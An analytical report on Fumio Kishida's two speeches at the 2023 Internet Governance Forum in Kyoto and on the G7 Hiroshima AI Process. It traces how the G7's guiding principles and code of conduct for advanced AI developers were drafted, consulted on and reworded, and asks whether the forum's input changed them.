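# Fumio Kishida's 2023 Internet Governance Forum speeches and the Hiroshima AI Process

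## What Kishida said in Kyoto and the G7 process behind it

On 9 October 2023 Fumio Kishida, then Prime Minister of Japan, spoke twice at a United Nations conference on internet policy in Kyoto. In the second speech he presented the Hiroshima AI Process, an attempt by the Group of Seven (G7) to agree on common rules for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request. He told the audience that their views would feed into the work. Three weeks later the G7 leaders welcomed eleven voluntary principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most capable systems. It is less clear whether the people in Kyoto helped shape those documents or mainly heard about them.

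The conference was the yearly meeting of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), where governments, companies, technical experts, academics and civil society groups discuss internet policy as equals, an arrangement usually called "multi-stakeholder". Governments called for the forum at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in Tunis, and WSIS's *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) sets out its mandate. Participants may discuss public policy, exchange good practice, draw attention to emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". The forum has no oversight function and its outputs are not binding, so nobody in Kyoto could have required the G7 to consider their views. This did not change in December 2025, when member states made the forum a permanent UN body in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*. They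 called on UN bodies to take the forum's outcomes into account, but that request does not apply to groups like the G7.

The Kyoto meeting ran from 8 to 12 October. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported in *Results of the Internet Governance Forum Kyoto 2023* (2023) that 6,279 people attended in person, a record for the forum, and at least 3,000 more took part online. One of the eight sub-themes was AI and emerging technologies.

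The G7 is a much smaller group, made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part. The Japanese foreign ministry's *Diplomatic Bluebook 2024* describes its members as sharing basic values such as democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Japan held the presidency in 2023 and hosted the leaders' summit in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May, so Kishida came to Kyoto as host of the UN forum and chair of the seven governments doing the drafting.

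### From a plan for talks to a list of ten principles

Generative AI came onto the G7's agenda that spring. Digital ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April, and in the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) they said they planned to convene discussions on generative AI. They suggested covering governance, intellectual property (including copyright), transparency, disinformation and responsible use. They also called the IGF the leading multi-stakeholder forum for internet policy, promised to work for the success of its October meeting in Kyoto, and said they would present there a collection of existing practices against disinformation. That collection was separate from the AI rules, but it shows that the ministers thought of Kyoto partly as a place to display finished work.

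Three weeks later, on 20 May, the G7 leaders named the talks the Hiroshima AI Process. In their *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023), they told the relevant ministers to set it up through a G7 working group, "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year". The ministers were to work inclusively and with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The OECD researches policy and sets standards for its mostly wealthy member countries. GPAI is an international initiative that runs practical AI projects, and the G7 had supported its launch in 2020. The leaders' list of possible topics was nearly identical to the ministers' April list. They also accepted that policy instruments for trustworthy AI might differ between members.

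Over the summer the OECD sent G7 members a questionnaire on the opportunities and risks they saw, and published the answers in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The respondents were all G7 members, so this first stocktaking recorded those governments' priorities. The ministers said they also planned to seek the views of academics, civil society and industry.

Some time before September, Japan's Cabinet Office set out the schedule for the rest of the year in a one-page plan, *広島AIプロセスの今後の進め方* (2023, roughly "next steps for the Hiroshima AI Process"). Ministers would meet online around September and compile an interim report for a video conference of G7 leaders in the autumn. On 9 October, a high-level session at the IGF in Kyoto would share the process with a wider public and hear opinions from countries outside the G7, international organisations, industry,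 academia and civil society. Ministers would meet again in November or December to compile the final results.

The ministers met for an hour on 7 September, from 8 to 9 p.m. Japanese time, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting on Hiroshima AI Process* (2023). The OECD and GPAI were the only outside bodies present. An hour is not long enough to negotiate a text, so the working group must have done most of the drafting beforehand. In the statement they adopted (G7, 2023), the ministers endorsed four things: the OECD's report, work towards guiding principles for all AI actors (developers, deployers and users), a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems, and joint projects such as research on detecting AI-made disinformation. "Advanced AI systems" is the G7's term for the most capable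 generative systems and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

The statement also contains the first outline of the rules. The ministers wrote that principles for developers "could include but are not limited to" ten items, which in plain words ask developers to:

1. take safety measures and consider risks to society before releasing a system;
2. try to find and reduce vulnerabilities after release;
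3. report publicly what a model can do, where it falls short, and which uses suit it;
4. work towards sharing information responsibly with governments, civil society, academics and one another;
5. draw up and disclose plans for managing risk, including privacy and AI governance policies;
6. invest in security, against insiders as well as outside attackers;
7. develop watermarks or other techniques that let users recognise AI-generated content;
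8. give priority to research and investment that reduce societal, environmental and safety risks;
9. give priority to systems that address great problems such as the climate crisis, global health and education;
10. help develop international technical standards, and follow them.

The ministers listed only headings and left nearly all the detail for later. They said they would keep considering copyright and data protection as part of the principles, and they described the wider framework as a living document. But a month before Kishida spoke in Kyoto, the seven governments had already agreed whom the first rules would address and roughly what they would cover. Because this list predates the forum, nothing on it can be counted as a change the forum made.

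### Two speeches in one morning

Kishida gave his two speeches close together, and they are easy to confuse. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan posted both in English under the title *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023) and labelled each a provisional translation. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023* (2023) provides live captions of the morning's proceedings, with a warning that they are not authoritative. The captions do contain errors. In them, Kishida praises the hospitality of "Tokyo" in a sentence about Kyoto, and promises international "roles" where he plainly meant rules. They are still useful for establishing the order of events and checking the official translation.

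In his first speech, which opened the forum, Kishida said that the IGF's open, democratic and inclusive processes matched Japan's basic values, and called the internet an engine of economic growth and a foundation of democratic society. He said it also brings illegal and harmful information, disinformation, cyberattacks and cybercrime, and he committed Japan to the multi-stakeholder approach as the way to address them. He also endorsed Data Free Flow with Trust, a policy Japan has long promoted, under which data should cross borders freely so long as people can trust how others will handle it.

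He did not mention AI at that ceremony. The subject came up in a video message from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who said he was appointing an advisory board on AI that would give preliminary recommendations by the end of the year, the same deadline as the G7's. The UN was starting its own work on AI governance while the host of its forum promoted a parallel effort by the G7.

Kishida made all of his Kyoto remarks about generative AI in his keynote at the forum's High-Level Panel V on artificial intelligence. A panel discussion followed.

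### The keynote, step by step

Kishida began by comparing generative AI to the internet. He said people had called AI an innovation on the same scale, and that just as the internet had connected people across time and space and advanced democracy, the economy and society, AI was "about to change human history". The comparison suited an audience of internet specialists, but it was one-sided. He mentioned only the internet's benefits, although his opening remarks had also covered its harms. He talked about meetings with young researchers and developers, new drugs, new medical treatments and more efficient work.

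Kishida then said that his government would draw up an economic package by the end of October, with support for building computing services and foundation models, and for the use of AI in medicine and in small and medium-sized companies. He presented this domestic industrial policy before he discussed risk. Japan wanted to lead the writing of rules for an industry that it was also about to subsidise, which helps to explain the tone of the speech. The two aims are compatible, and the September statement likewise pairs guardrails with innovation.

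The only danger Kishida named was "sophisticated fake images and disinformation that cause social disruption". He introduced it with "such as", so he meant it as an example. The OECD report had listed disinformation among six areas of concern across the G7. Kishida did not raise the other five as risks in his keynote: transparency, intellectual property, privacy and personal data, fairness, and security and safety. Copyright is the most noticeable omission, because it appears in the April declaration, the May communiqué and the September statement. He also did not mention the more extreme fears about AI, though Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, the OECD's Deputy Secretary-General, acknowledged in his own keynote shortly afterwards that "some even talk about existential threats".

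Only the seventh of the ten items in the September outline of the Hiroshima AI Process deals directly with fake content, but someone who knew the process only from Kishida's speech would have thought it was mostly about that. A short speech by a head of government didn't need to cover every item, and disinformation was a natural choice because it was already a theme of the forum.

His remedy was to develop technologies that "prove and confirm the originator of the information", which he said would be effective in spreading reliable information. The captions also use the term "provenance technologies". These attach a verifiable mark of origin to a news story or an image so that readers can check who issued it, whereas the kind of watermark in the September outline tells users that a machine made the content. Kishida did not discuss the limits of provenance. Knowing who published a claim does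 not establish that it is true, and the technology reveals little about the mass of material that carries no mark. He also did not say who should build the technology or whether anyone should have to use it. He said only that many stakeholders had roles to play and that the international community should act in solidarity.

He then called for using "the wisdom of mankind" to find a balance between promotion and regulation, but he did not say where he thought that balance lay.

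### What the leaders had asked for

In the middle of the keynote, Kishida described the G7's work, mostly accurately. He said that he had proposed the Hiroshima AI Process at the May summit, that the other leaders had agreed, and that they had instructed their ministers to deliver results within the year. His claim to have proposed the process needs a small qualification, because the G7's digital ministers had announced talks on the same topics three weeks before the summit, though three Japanese ministers chaired their meeting.

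Kishida's claim about results goes further than the communiqué, in which the leaders set a deadline for discussions but did not ask for principles, a code or any other product. The stronger version predates his Kyoto speech. *G-7 Leaders Agree to Set Up 'Hiroshima Process' to Govern AI* (2023), a Bloomberg story that Caixin published on 20 May, cited a leaders' statement from the previous day and reported that the governments would hold cabinet-level talks and present the results by the end of the year. The leaders probably expected more than the communiqué records.

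The September statement promises guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, neither of which the April declaration or the May communiqué had promised. The G7 governments therefore moved from discussing generative AI to drafting rules for it over the summer, among themselves and before the IGF met.

Kishida's timetable had two stages and matched the ministers' statement. The G7 would first, as an urgent matter, finish principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems, in time for an online summit that autumn. By the end of the year, it would produce guiding principles for all AI actors. Developers came first because the ministers believed that they played a critical role and that the technology was improving fast. This order also left the least time for outside comment on the work that would affect AI companies most directly.

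### The promise to listen

Kishida went on to say that because generative AI crosses borders and concerns people everywhere, the Hiroshima AI Process would "take advantage of this IGF opportunity to incorporate a wide range of views". Any claim that the forum influenced the process rests on this sentence. "Incorporate" is a strong verb, since it means putting views into the text and not just hearing them.

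He did not explain how that would happen, name the questions on which the G7 wanted advice, mention the ten possible principles, or say who would pass the session's comments to the drafters. The September statement was already public, but the G7 did not release a draft for comment until four days after he spoke. According to *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023), the summary of the September meeting by Japan's Cabinet Office, the ministers had already committed to taking in a broad range of views, so Kishida was announcing where a promised consultation would begin.

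The Cabinet Office's plan is more specific than Kishida's speech about where the opinions from Kyoto would go. It ties them to the ministers' meeting at the end of the year, which was to take account of the earlier discussions. The interim report was to go from the September meeting to the autumn summit. Kyoto fell before that summit, so drafters could have used what they heard there. But the plan suggests that the forum would mainly inform the later, broader set of principles, a distinction Kishida did not draw.

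### "International rules"

Near the end, Kishida said that by listening to stakeholders from beyond the G7, "we will lead the creation of international rules". He said these rules would let the whole international community, including the Global South (broadly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), enjoy safe generative AI, economic growth and better living conditions.

The word "rules" somewhat overstates what the September statement set out. The ministers had written that each jurisdiction might take its own approach to the principles, through legal frameworks, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a combination of these. One government could pass a law while another asked companies for a pledge, and both would be acting on the same G7 text. The governments would share a set of aims, but whether a company had to meet them would depend on where it operated.

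Translation does not explain the word. The captions, once corrected for the obvious slip, agree with the official English, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had used the same expression a month before, when it described the September meeting as working "toward forming international rules surrounding generative AI". The ministers' joint statement does not contain the phrase. The Japanese government seems to have liked to use "international rules" to describe a project that the seven governments together described more cautiously. But Kishida had named the actual instruments, guiding principles and a code of conduct, about a minute earlier, so an attentive listener would have known what he meant.

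The promise to the Global South is similarly loose. Kishida offered developing countries the benefits of the rules and a hearing while the G7 wrote them, but no share in the drafting. He spoke of the entire international community. The ministers had also written of the common good worldwide, but they called for guardrails and for international cooperation with "like-minded" partners, including like-minded developing countries. Kishida closed by saying he hoped people would remember the session as a turning point in the discussion of generative AI.

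Reporters that day mostly led with other parts of the speech. Nordot, a Japanese news platform, led with the economic package and the support for AI development, though its third sentence noted that the G7 process would use the forum's discussions. The Japan Times (2023) and Arab News' *G-7 to draw up AI code of conduct this autumn* (2023), a Jiji news agency report, both led with the autumn video conference and wrote that Kishida had "unveiled" the plan for it, although the Cabinet Office had tentatively scheduled it before September. Their opening paragraphs are nearly identical, but they describe the purpose of the Hiroshima AI Process differently. Arab News calls it an initiative for "international rulemaking", while The Japan Times calls it one for "international best practices". Both attributed their description to Kishida.

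## How the forum was used to present and discuss the G7 plan

Japan started collecting views on 8 October, the evening before Kishida spoke, when its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications held a ninety-minute panel at the forum on the benefits of generative AI. Yoichi Iida, the official who chaired the G7's working group and ran the drafting, moderated the panel. According to captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Multistakeholoder cooperation to maximize benefits of genAI* (2023), he called the session "one of the very first steps" in sharing the G7's ideas with others. The working group had already held dozens of online meetings by then.

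Iida said that early in the year he had tried to bring the European members, which were moving toward binding law, closer to the non-binding approach of Japan and the United States. When that proved difficult, the G7 settled on "interoperability", the idea that different national rules should be transparent and predictable enough for companies to work under all of them. He said the ministers' ten items were on the ministry's website and the working group was still filling in the details.

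He did not ask the panellists about those ten items, and said he wanted to concentrate on the positive side. Meta, Microsoft and the Japanese company Preferred Networks described their products, and officials from Brazil and Indonesia described what their countries needed. A speaker for an Indian civil society organisation, whom Digital Watch's *Multi-stakeholder Discussion on issues about Generative AI* (2023) identifies as Amrita Choudhury, made the sharpest comment. She said it would be good to widen the Hiroshima talks, because otherwise they remained an "exclusive club" of seven countries. Iida answered that the G7 had never tried to be exclusive. Daisuke Hayashi of the World Bank said the seven already found consensus difficult, and more countries would make it harder. Time then ran out, and the captions contain no audience questions.

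### Ressa's warning

The AI special session began at eleven the next morning. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner who runs the Philippine news site Rappler, gave a keynote after Kishida's. According to the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *Opening Session* (2023), she thanked Japan for its initiative on generative AI and then discussed social media, which she called people's first contact with AI.

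Kishida had worried about convincing fakes, but Ressa blamed the platforms' business model. She said that platforms sell attention, that lies spread faster than facts, especially when they carry fear, anger and hate, and that authoritarians had exploited this design. She wanted an end to "surveillance for profit" and bias in code, and support for journalism as "an antidote to tyranny". None of the ten items that ministers published in September concerned how companies make money, so Ressa was questioning the scope of the G7 plan more deeply than anyone on the panel would.

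Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen of the OECD spoke next. He asked whether the design of AI systems needed hard rules and how to keep a few countries or companies from controlling powerful technology, and admitted that he did not have all the answers. The announcer then said that Kishida could not stay. Kishida, who had asked for the panelists' views, left before they gave any. Heads of government rarely sit through panels, though, and the responsible minister, Junji Suzuki, remained on stage.

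### Who could read the draft

Suzuki summarised the draft principles and code for developers under three headings: reducing risks, disclosing and sharing information, and research and investment. The only item he mentioned that was not already on the September list was a call for developers to make sure that appropriate data goes into their systems.

The moderator, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, also mentioned data controls in one of her questions, so the working group had evidently added the subject before the panel met. This means the drafters were working from a newer text than the one on the ministry's website.

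The public could not yet see that newer text. The G7 released the draft on 13 October, according to the law firm Covington (2023), and the European Commission's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023) gives the same date for the launch of the Commission's survey on it.

The panellists may have known more about the draft than most of the audience, who had only the September headings and a spoken summary. When Jun Murai, a computer scientist at Keio University, lost his place, Ema told him that they were on "question number seven", which suggests that the speakers had a numbered list in front of them. Two other remarks could mean that some speakers had also read the draft, but neither proves it. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, referred to technical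 standards as "point 10". Suzuki had not read out any such number, but standards are the tenth item on the public September list. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that work on watermarking was in "the draft Hiroshima code of conduct", which he could have learned from Suzuki and Ema earlier in the session.

### Ten prepared questions

Suzuki, one of the nine panellists, presented the plan and closed the session, so Ema put her questions to the other eight. She asked ten questions, each addressed to one, two or three speakers. In most of them, she treated some part of the draft as settled and asked how companies should carry it out, including which risks to tackle first, what to put in transparency reports, and which security measures to pay for. She did not ask whether a voluntary code was enough, or whether the G7 was right to deal with developers before everyone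 else. In her seventh question, which was more open, she asked whether there should be tools to monitor how organisations follow the code and to hold them accountable.

Clegg and Google's Kent Walker answered the first and last questions. Walker praised the Hiroshima AI Process and asked governments to weigh hard trade-offs, such as openness against security. He described Google's existing work, including SynthID, which marks the pixels of AI-made images so that software can still recognise the images after someone alters them. He also said that something can be "authenticated and still false", which was a good reply to Kishida's hopes for provenance technology.

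Clegg mainly asked for openness. Without it, he said, only a few institutions with enough money, chips and data would develop the technology. Meta had released its Llama models for others to download and build on, so he was also defending his company's strategy. He wanted industry and governments to agree quickly on common ways to identify AI-made images and video before the 2024 elections, which he thought more pressing than theories about machines that act on their own. He also doubted that risk depends only on a model's size.

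Neither man objected to anything in the draft, much of which matched what their companies already did or had promised. The previous evening, Meta's Melinda Claybaugh had mentioned the voluntary commitments that her company and others made at the White House in July. One was to invest in research on society's problems, and the September list contains a very similar item.

### What the other speakers wanted

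Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers and a vice president at Google, chaired the forum's Leadership Panel. He wanted developers to disclose where their training material came from and what they knew about the conditions in which their systems misbehave. He praised the European Union for grading AI applications by risk, and said that safety should be the most important measure in high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis.

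Denise Wong, an official at Singapore's media and technology regulator, had a similar list. She wanted developers to say how they built and tested a model, what types of data they trained it on, and whether they would use what people typed into it for further training. This information would be in a standard form, so that companies building on a model could judge its risks. More broadly, she proposed a framework of shared responsibility, in which governments and industry would decide together who must do what at each stage from development to use. This is in tension with the G7's decision to settle developers' duties first, because those duties depend partly on what those who deploy and use the models have to do.

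On monitoring, Murai said that companies should assess themselves but that an independent third party should also be involved. He did not say who that should be or what powers it should have. Still, this was one of the most consequential suggestions of the morning, because companies have an incentive to assess themselves favorably.

Luciano Mazza de Andrade of Brazil's foreign ministry argued that the G7's idea of risk was too narrow. A few companies, mostly in G7 countries, had built the large language models, and AI could greatly widen the gap between rich and poor countries. He wanted the drafters to count this widening gap as a risk in its own right. He said developers should make systems "inclusive by design", just as they build safety in from the start under "safety by design". He also wanted developers to adapt models and training data to local conditions, and he wanted countries to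 support local companies that build applications.

Bogdan-Martin discussed the same problem in terms of infrastructure. She said about 2.6 billion people were still offline and could not take part in the AI revolution without being part of the digital one. She suggested including connectivity in the principles and the code, perhaps with specific commitments from companies on skills training and the gender gap. She also wanted technical standards to be a prerequisite for implementing the guidelines.

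Nezar Patria, Indonesia's vice minister for communications, applauded Japan for involving people beyond the G7. He also talked about his country's AI ethics guidelines and the risk of disinformation in its coming election. When Ema asked how to bring more people into the discussion, he said that this was still a big question for Indonesia too.

### A second request for advice

Several speakers from outside the G7 wanted other institutions involved. Wong named the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Forum of Small States, a grouping at the UN. Mazza said that the talks should "in due course" expand to multilateral bodies, meaning those open to all countries, and he encouraged governments to back the UN's own negotiations. Bogdan-Martin urged the G7 to use the UN as a catalyst and pointed to the AI advisory body that Guterres had announced that morning.

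In his video message, Guterres had also asked the forum for "critical input" and warned against duplication. Bogdan-Martin expected his advisory body's recommendations to inform the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy planned for 2024. The audience had therefore heard two requests for advice in one morning, for two processes with the same deadline. No speaker called the processes rivals, but they differed considerably for a country like Brazil, which would have a seat at the negotiations over the UN compact, whereas the G7 was offering to hear its views.

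### The Commission's announcement

That afternoon Věra Jourová, the European Commission's vice-president for values and transparency, told the forum about another way to comment. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Opening Statements from Stakeholders* (2023), she said "today we have agreed" to launch stakeholder consultations on the draft principles, led by Suzuki. The G7 would use the feedback to finish the code of conduct and would invite all developers of generative AI to sign up. She described the result as a bridge until regulation was in place, and added that the EU's AI Act would give the principles legal force.

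The Commission was not entirely consistent about what the consultation covered. Its notice on Věra Jourová's trip, published by EU Reporter as *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum* (2023), describes a consultation on the code of conduct, while in Kyoto she spoke of one on the principles. She announced it after the panel had ended. Officials used the forum to publicise the consultation, but the formal chance to comment on a written text came later, online.

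### Whether the session was a consultation

Japan's communications ministry describes the Kyoto meeting as a "multi-stakeholder consultation" on the Hiroshima AI Process in the Internet Governance Forum's *High-level review of AI governance* (2024), a page about a session the ministry ran at the following year's forum. The description has some basis, since Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and a UN agency all spoke on the panel, and some of them made specific proposals. In his closing remarks, Suzuki said that Japan would aim to reflect the panel's opinions in the Hiroshima AI Process. *AI rules to reflect various opinions* (2023), a Jiji news agency report in Arab News, added that the government would also consider proposals from academic organisations and industry groups.

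Japan could also point to the size of the forum. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Summary* (2023) reports 11,145 registrations and a record number of attendees in Kyoto, who came from 178 countries. But those figures are for a five-day event with 355 sessions, most of which had nothing to do with the G7. They show how many people Japan could reach, but not how many it consulted.

At the AI special session, the audience only listened. Suzuki had asked for frank opinions, and Ema remarked that everyone must have lots of questions, but the captions contain none from the floor. No civil society organisation was on the panel, although Suzuki thanked "representatives of civil society" for their opinions at the end. Ressa came closest to representing one, but she had spoken before the discussion started. Two of the nine panellists, counting Cerf, worked for Google, and Suzuki also met executives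 from Google and Meta separately at the venue. As host, Japan organised the high-level sessions jointly with the UN, so it had some influence over the format.

The official accounts record little of what the panellists asked for. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported that the process had been "widely communicated to the international community" and that the panellists supported it, but listed none of their suggestions. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 High Level Session V on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a summary of about a page, is more useful. It also opens by reporting general support, but it includes Mazza's warning about the digital divide, the call to involve more countries and companies, and suggestions that the G7 clarify responsibilities and promote transparency.

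That summary omits much of the more demanding advice, including calls for disclosure of training data sources, third-party assessment, connectivity commitments and a move to multilateral bodies. It also presents open-source models as an effective answer to the digital divide. Clegg had argued this on the panel, while Mazza had asked for local adaptation and local companies. A drafter relying on the summary would have learned that people liked the plan and wanted it to be more inclusive, but would have found few proposals specific enough to change a clause.

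Compared with an ordinary consultation, where people can read a proposal and respond to it, the session was mainly a presentation, with some good advice from invited guests. The advice could still have had an effect, because the people responsible for the drafting were present.

### What the forum itself published

Discussion was more open at a town hall on generative AI in developing countries, which Tomoyuki Naito of the Kobe Institute of Computing ran on 10 October. He used Kishida's speech as part of the background. Fewer than a hundred people attended in person. According to the machine-written summary in Digital Watch's *Impact of the Rise of Generative AI on Developing Countries* (2023), audience members asked whether AI would help authoritarian rulers and whether it would leave poorly resourced countries further behind. Robert Ford Nkusi, a panellist from Rwanda, suggested that the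 G7 could learn from African successes such as mobile money. But the Japanese government's plan for the year had named only the high-level session as a place to hear opinions on the Hiroshima AI Process.

Discussions like these could reach a wider public through the Internet Governance Forum's *Kyoto IGF Messages* (2023), the main written product of the meeting. Session organisers submitted their key points, the forum's secretariat turned them into draft messages, and anyone could then comment. *Kyoto IGF Messages* names the G7 process once, in its section on AI, as an example of "considerable progress" on global principles, and says the task now is to put them into practice. It describes codes of conduct and self-assessment as important but says regulation is also necessary. It also includes some of the panel's advice, including Wong's points about clarifying responsibilities and labelling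 AI-made content.

One message, which reads almost like a comment on the AI special session, says that high-level dialogues and "curated expert groups" need to be balanced by discussions open to all. The forum did not address these messages to the G7 in particular, and its organisers expected them to inform the UN's Global Digital Compact. They would also have come too late for the first G7 texts, because comments on the draft messages closed on 31 October, according to IISD's *Internet Governance Forum Pivots to Global Digital Compact* (2023), and the G7 leaders had welcomed their principles and code the day before.

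## What the G7 adopted and whether Kyoto changed it

On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed eleven Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct. Ten of the principles came from the ministers' September list, and the working group had evidently added the eleventh, on data, before the Kyoto panel met. The forum could therefore influence mainly the wording, which did change between the consultation draft of 13 October and the final text, but mostly in ways that made the principles easier for companies to meet.

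### The principles and the Code

The two documents have nearly identical headings. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, a few sentences of explanation follow each heading. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains more specific actions. By now the G7 had filled in details under each of the ten headings from September and the new one on data. In order, it asks developers to:

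1. test systems for risks at several points, especially before release, using outside testers as well as their own;
2. encourage outsiders to report flaws after release, for example by offering prizes;
3. publish the results of safety evaluations and of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave;
4. work towards reporting incidents as well as sharing information, while protecting intellectual property;
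5. update their risk policies regularly and train staff to follow them;
6. limit access to model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy of the model;
7. mark AI-made content, where this is technically feasible;
8. make protecting children and avoiding disinformation part of their research on risk;
9. support training that helps students and workers benefit from AI;
10. help develop technical standards, including ones for telling AI-made content from other content;
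11. manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property, for instance by checking that a system does not reveal confidential material.

The Code is most specific about testing. It lists seven kinds of risk for developers to consider "as appropriate". A system might make it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It might endanger health or safety, for instance by interfering with critical infrastructure, or it might copy itself or train other models. It might also harm individuals and communities, for instance through discrimination, or threaten democratic values and human rights. The last risk is that an event sets off a chain reaction affecting as much as an entire city. Disinformation, the only danger Kishida had named in his keynote, is listed as one example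 of a threat to democratic values and human rights.

The G7 did not say how bad a test result has to be before a developer should hold a system back. In the introduction to each document, it told organisations not to develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, but did not define "substantial". Two companies could get the same result on the same test, make opposite decisions, and both say they had followed the Code.

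Following the Code is also voluntary. In places the G7 wrote that organisations "commit to" an action, but the Code contains no penalty for breaking a commitment. The governments did promise to develop monitoring tools, which later led to the OECD's Reporting Framework. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, warned that such principles may not be enough, because people harmed by a system could not use them to complain to a regulator or go to court. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presents the two documents as a complement to the EU's binding AI Act, which was still under negotiation, but this answers Shrishak's objection only for people in the EU.

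### Three weeks for comments

The G7 representatives probably had a few hours at most to work anything the panellists said into the draft. According to slides that Japan's Cabinet Office published in November, they agreed on the draft in principle at an informal meeting at the forum on 9 October, the day Kishida spoke. The slides don't give a time for the meeting, but the panel was due to end at 1 p.m., and Jourová told the forum that afternoon that the G7 had agreed to consult.

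The European Commission's survey ran from 13 to 20 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles* (2023). The accounting and consulting firm EY (2023) published its response on the original form, which shows the questions. The Commission asked people to rate each principle from one to five and to say who should monitor companies, and allowed up to 3,000 characters for suggested changes. It said the results would inform the EU's position in the G7 talks. Survey responses therefore had a clear route to the negotiators, whereas Kishida had not described one for comments made in Kyoto.

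Jones Day's *Draft Principles On Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation* (2023) reports that the US Patent and Trademark Office and the Departments of State and Commerce also asked for comments. Two of the published American responses are dated 24 October. Japan's consultation ran from that day to 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles* (2023). The Cabinet Office's response form, *意見書* ("written opinion"), was more detailed than the Commission's, with separate comments possible on each of the eight introductory paragraphs and the eleven principles.

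The leaders welcomed the final text on the seventh day of Japan's thirteen-day consultation, so comments sent in the last six days addressed a draft that the G7 had already replaced. Japanese officials planned to use the results for the broader framework due in December. Their slides present the public comments as a response to the leaders' instruction of 30 October to consult more widely, although the consultation had opened six days earlier.

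All three consultations were about the principles. The Code, which companies would be asked to endorse, did not go out for comment, so people outside the governments had no chance to respond to its list of seven risks. The principles also seem to have been finished in haste, since the final version still contains the draft's promise to write a code of conduct, even though the G7 published the code the same day.

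### How the wording changed

The consultation draft, which the European Commission published on 13 October, is the best baseline for judging what later comments could have changed. The table compares the draft with the September list and the final principles.

| Subject | September list | Consultation draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of principles | Ten | Eleven | Eleven |
| Systems covered | Advanced AI systems | Advanced AI systems | "The most advanced" systems |
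| Public reporting | For transparency | For transparency | For transparency and accountability |
| Marking AI-made content | Watermarks or other techniques | Adds proof of origin | Only "where technically feasible" |
| Heading on data | None | "Controls and audits" | "Measures and protections" |
| Data safeguards | None; topic still under consideration | Organisations "should commit" to them | Organisations are "encouraged" to take measures |

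The data principle changed the most. Under the draft, organisations would commit to safeguards, particularly before and during training, on personal data, copyrighted material and any data that could give a model harmful capabilities. In the final principles, the G7 encourages them to manage data quality to reduce harmful biases. It put privacy and copyright safeguards, which it also encourages, into the Code, although the new heading mentions personal data and intellectual property by name. The G7 dropped the reference to data that could give a model harmful capabilities. This is odd because, in the same package, it tells developers to test whether their models could help with weapons, and leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one way to reduce that risk.

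A smaller change affects privacy. In the draft, the mark on AI-made content was to identify the service or model "without including user information". In the final text, the mark "need not" include user information, so a company may include it.

Some edits strengthened the text. The G7 added evaluation reports to the information that developers should share, and datasets to the things they should secure. It also added a reference to accountability, but only as a purpose of public reporting, and the reference doesn't make companies answerable to anyone.

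### Which requests had a counterpart

Of the published responses from organisations, the closest to the final text came from SIIA (2023), an American trade association for software and information companies. SIIA asked the US government to limit the principles to models more powerful than any then available, to recognise that marking techniques needed more research and were unreliable on text, and to replace the data safeguards with a statement about obeying existing copyright law.

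The G7 partly met each request. It chose the vaguer phrase "most advanced", added the condition about technical feasibility but did not exempt text, and weakened the safeguards but kept intellectual property in the heading. SIIA also argued that a developer cannot prevent every misuse of a tool. The draft had told organisations not to develop or deploy systems "that violate human rights, undermine democratic values" or cause other listed harms. In the final version, the G7 dropped the words about violating human rights and told organisations not to develop or deploy systems "in a way that undermines" democratic values. The new wording focuses on how people build and use a system rather than on the system itself.

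Even so, SIIA may not have caused any of these changes. It sent its comments six days before the leaders acted, and two of its main requests were to bring the text closer to voluntary commitments that the White House had already agreed with AI companies. American negotiators had their own reasons to want that and could have proposed the same edits independently.

The US government also received the opposite advice on data that day. *DPE's Response to Department of Commerce and Department of State's Request* (2023), submitted by the Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO, on behalf of twelve unions in the arts, entertainment and media, asked the G7 to keep the draft's explicit wording on copyright and the transparency of training data. The G7 kept the sentence on transparency in the principles but moved the explicit mention of copyright to the Code. The negotiators had to choose between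 two groups on this point, and a match between the adopted text and one group's letter shows what they chose but not why they chose it.

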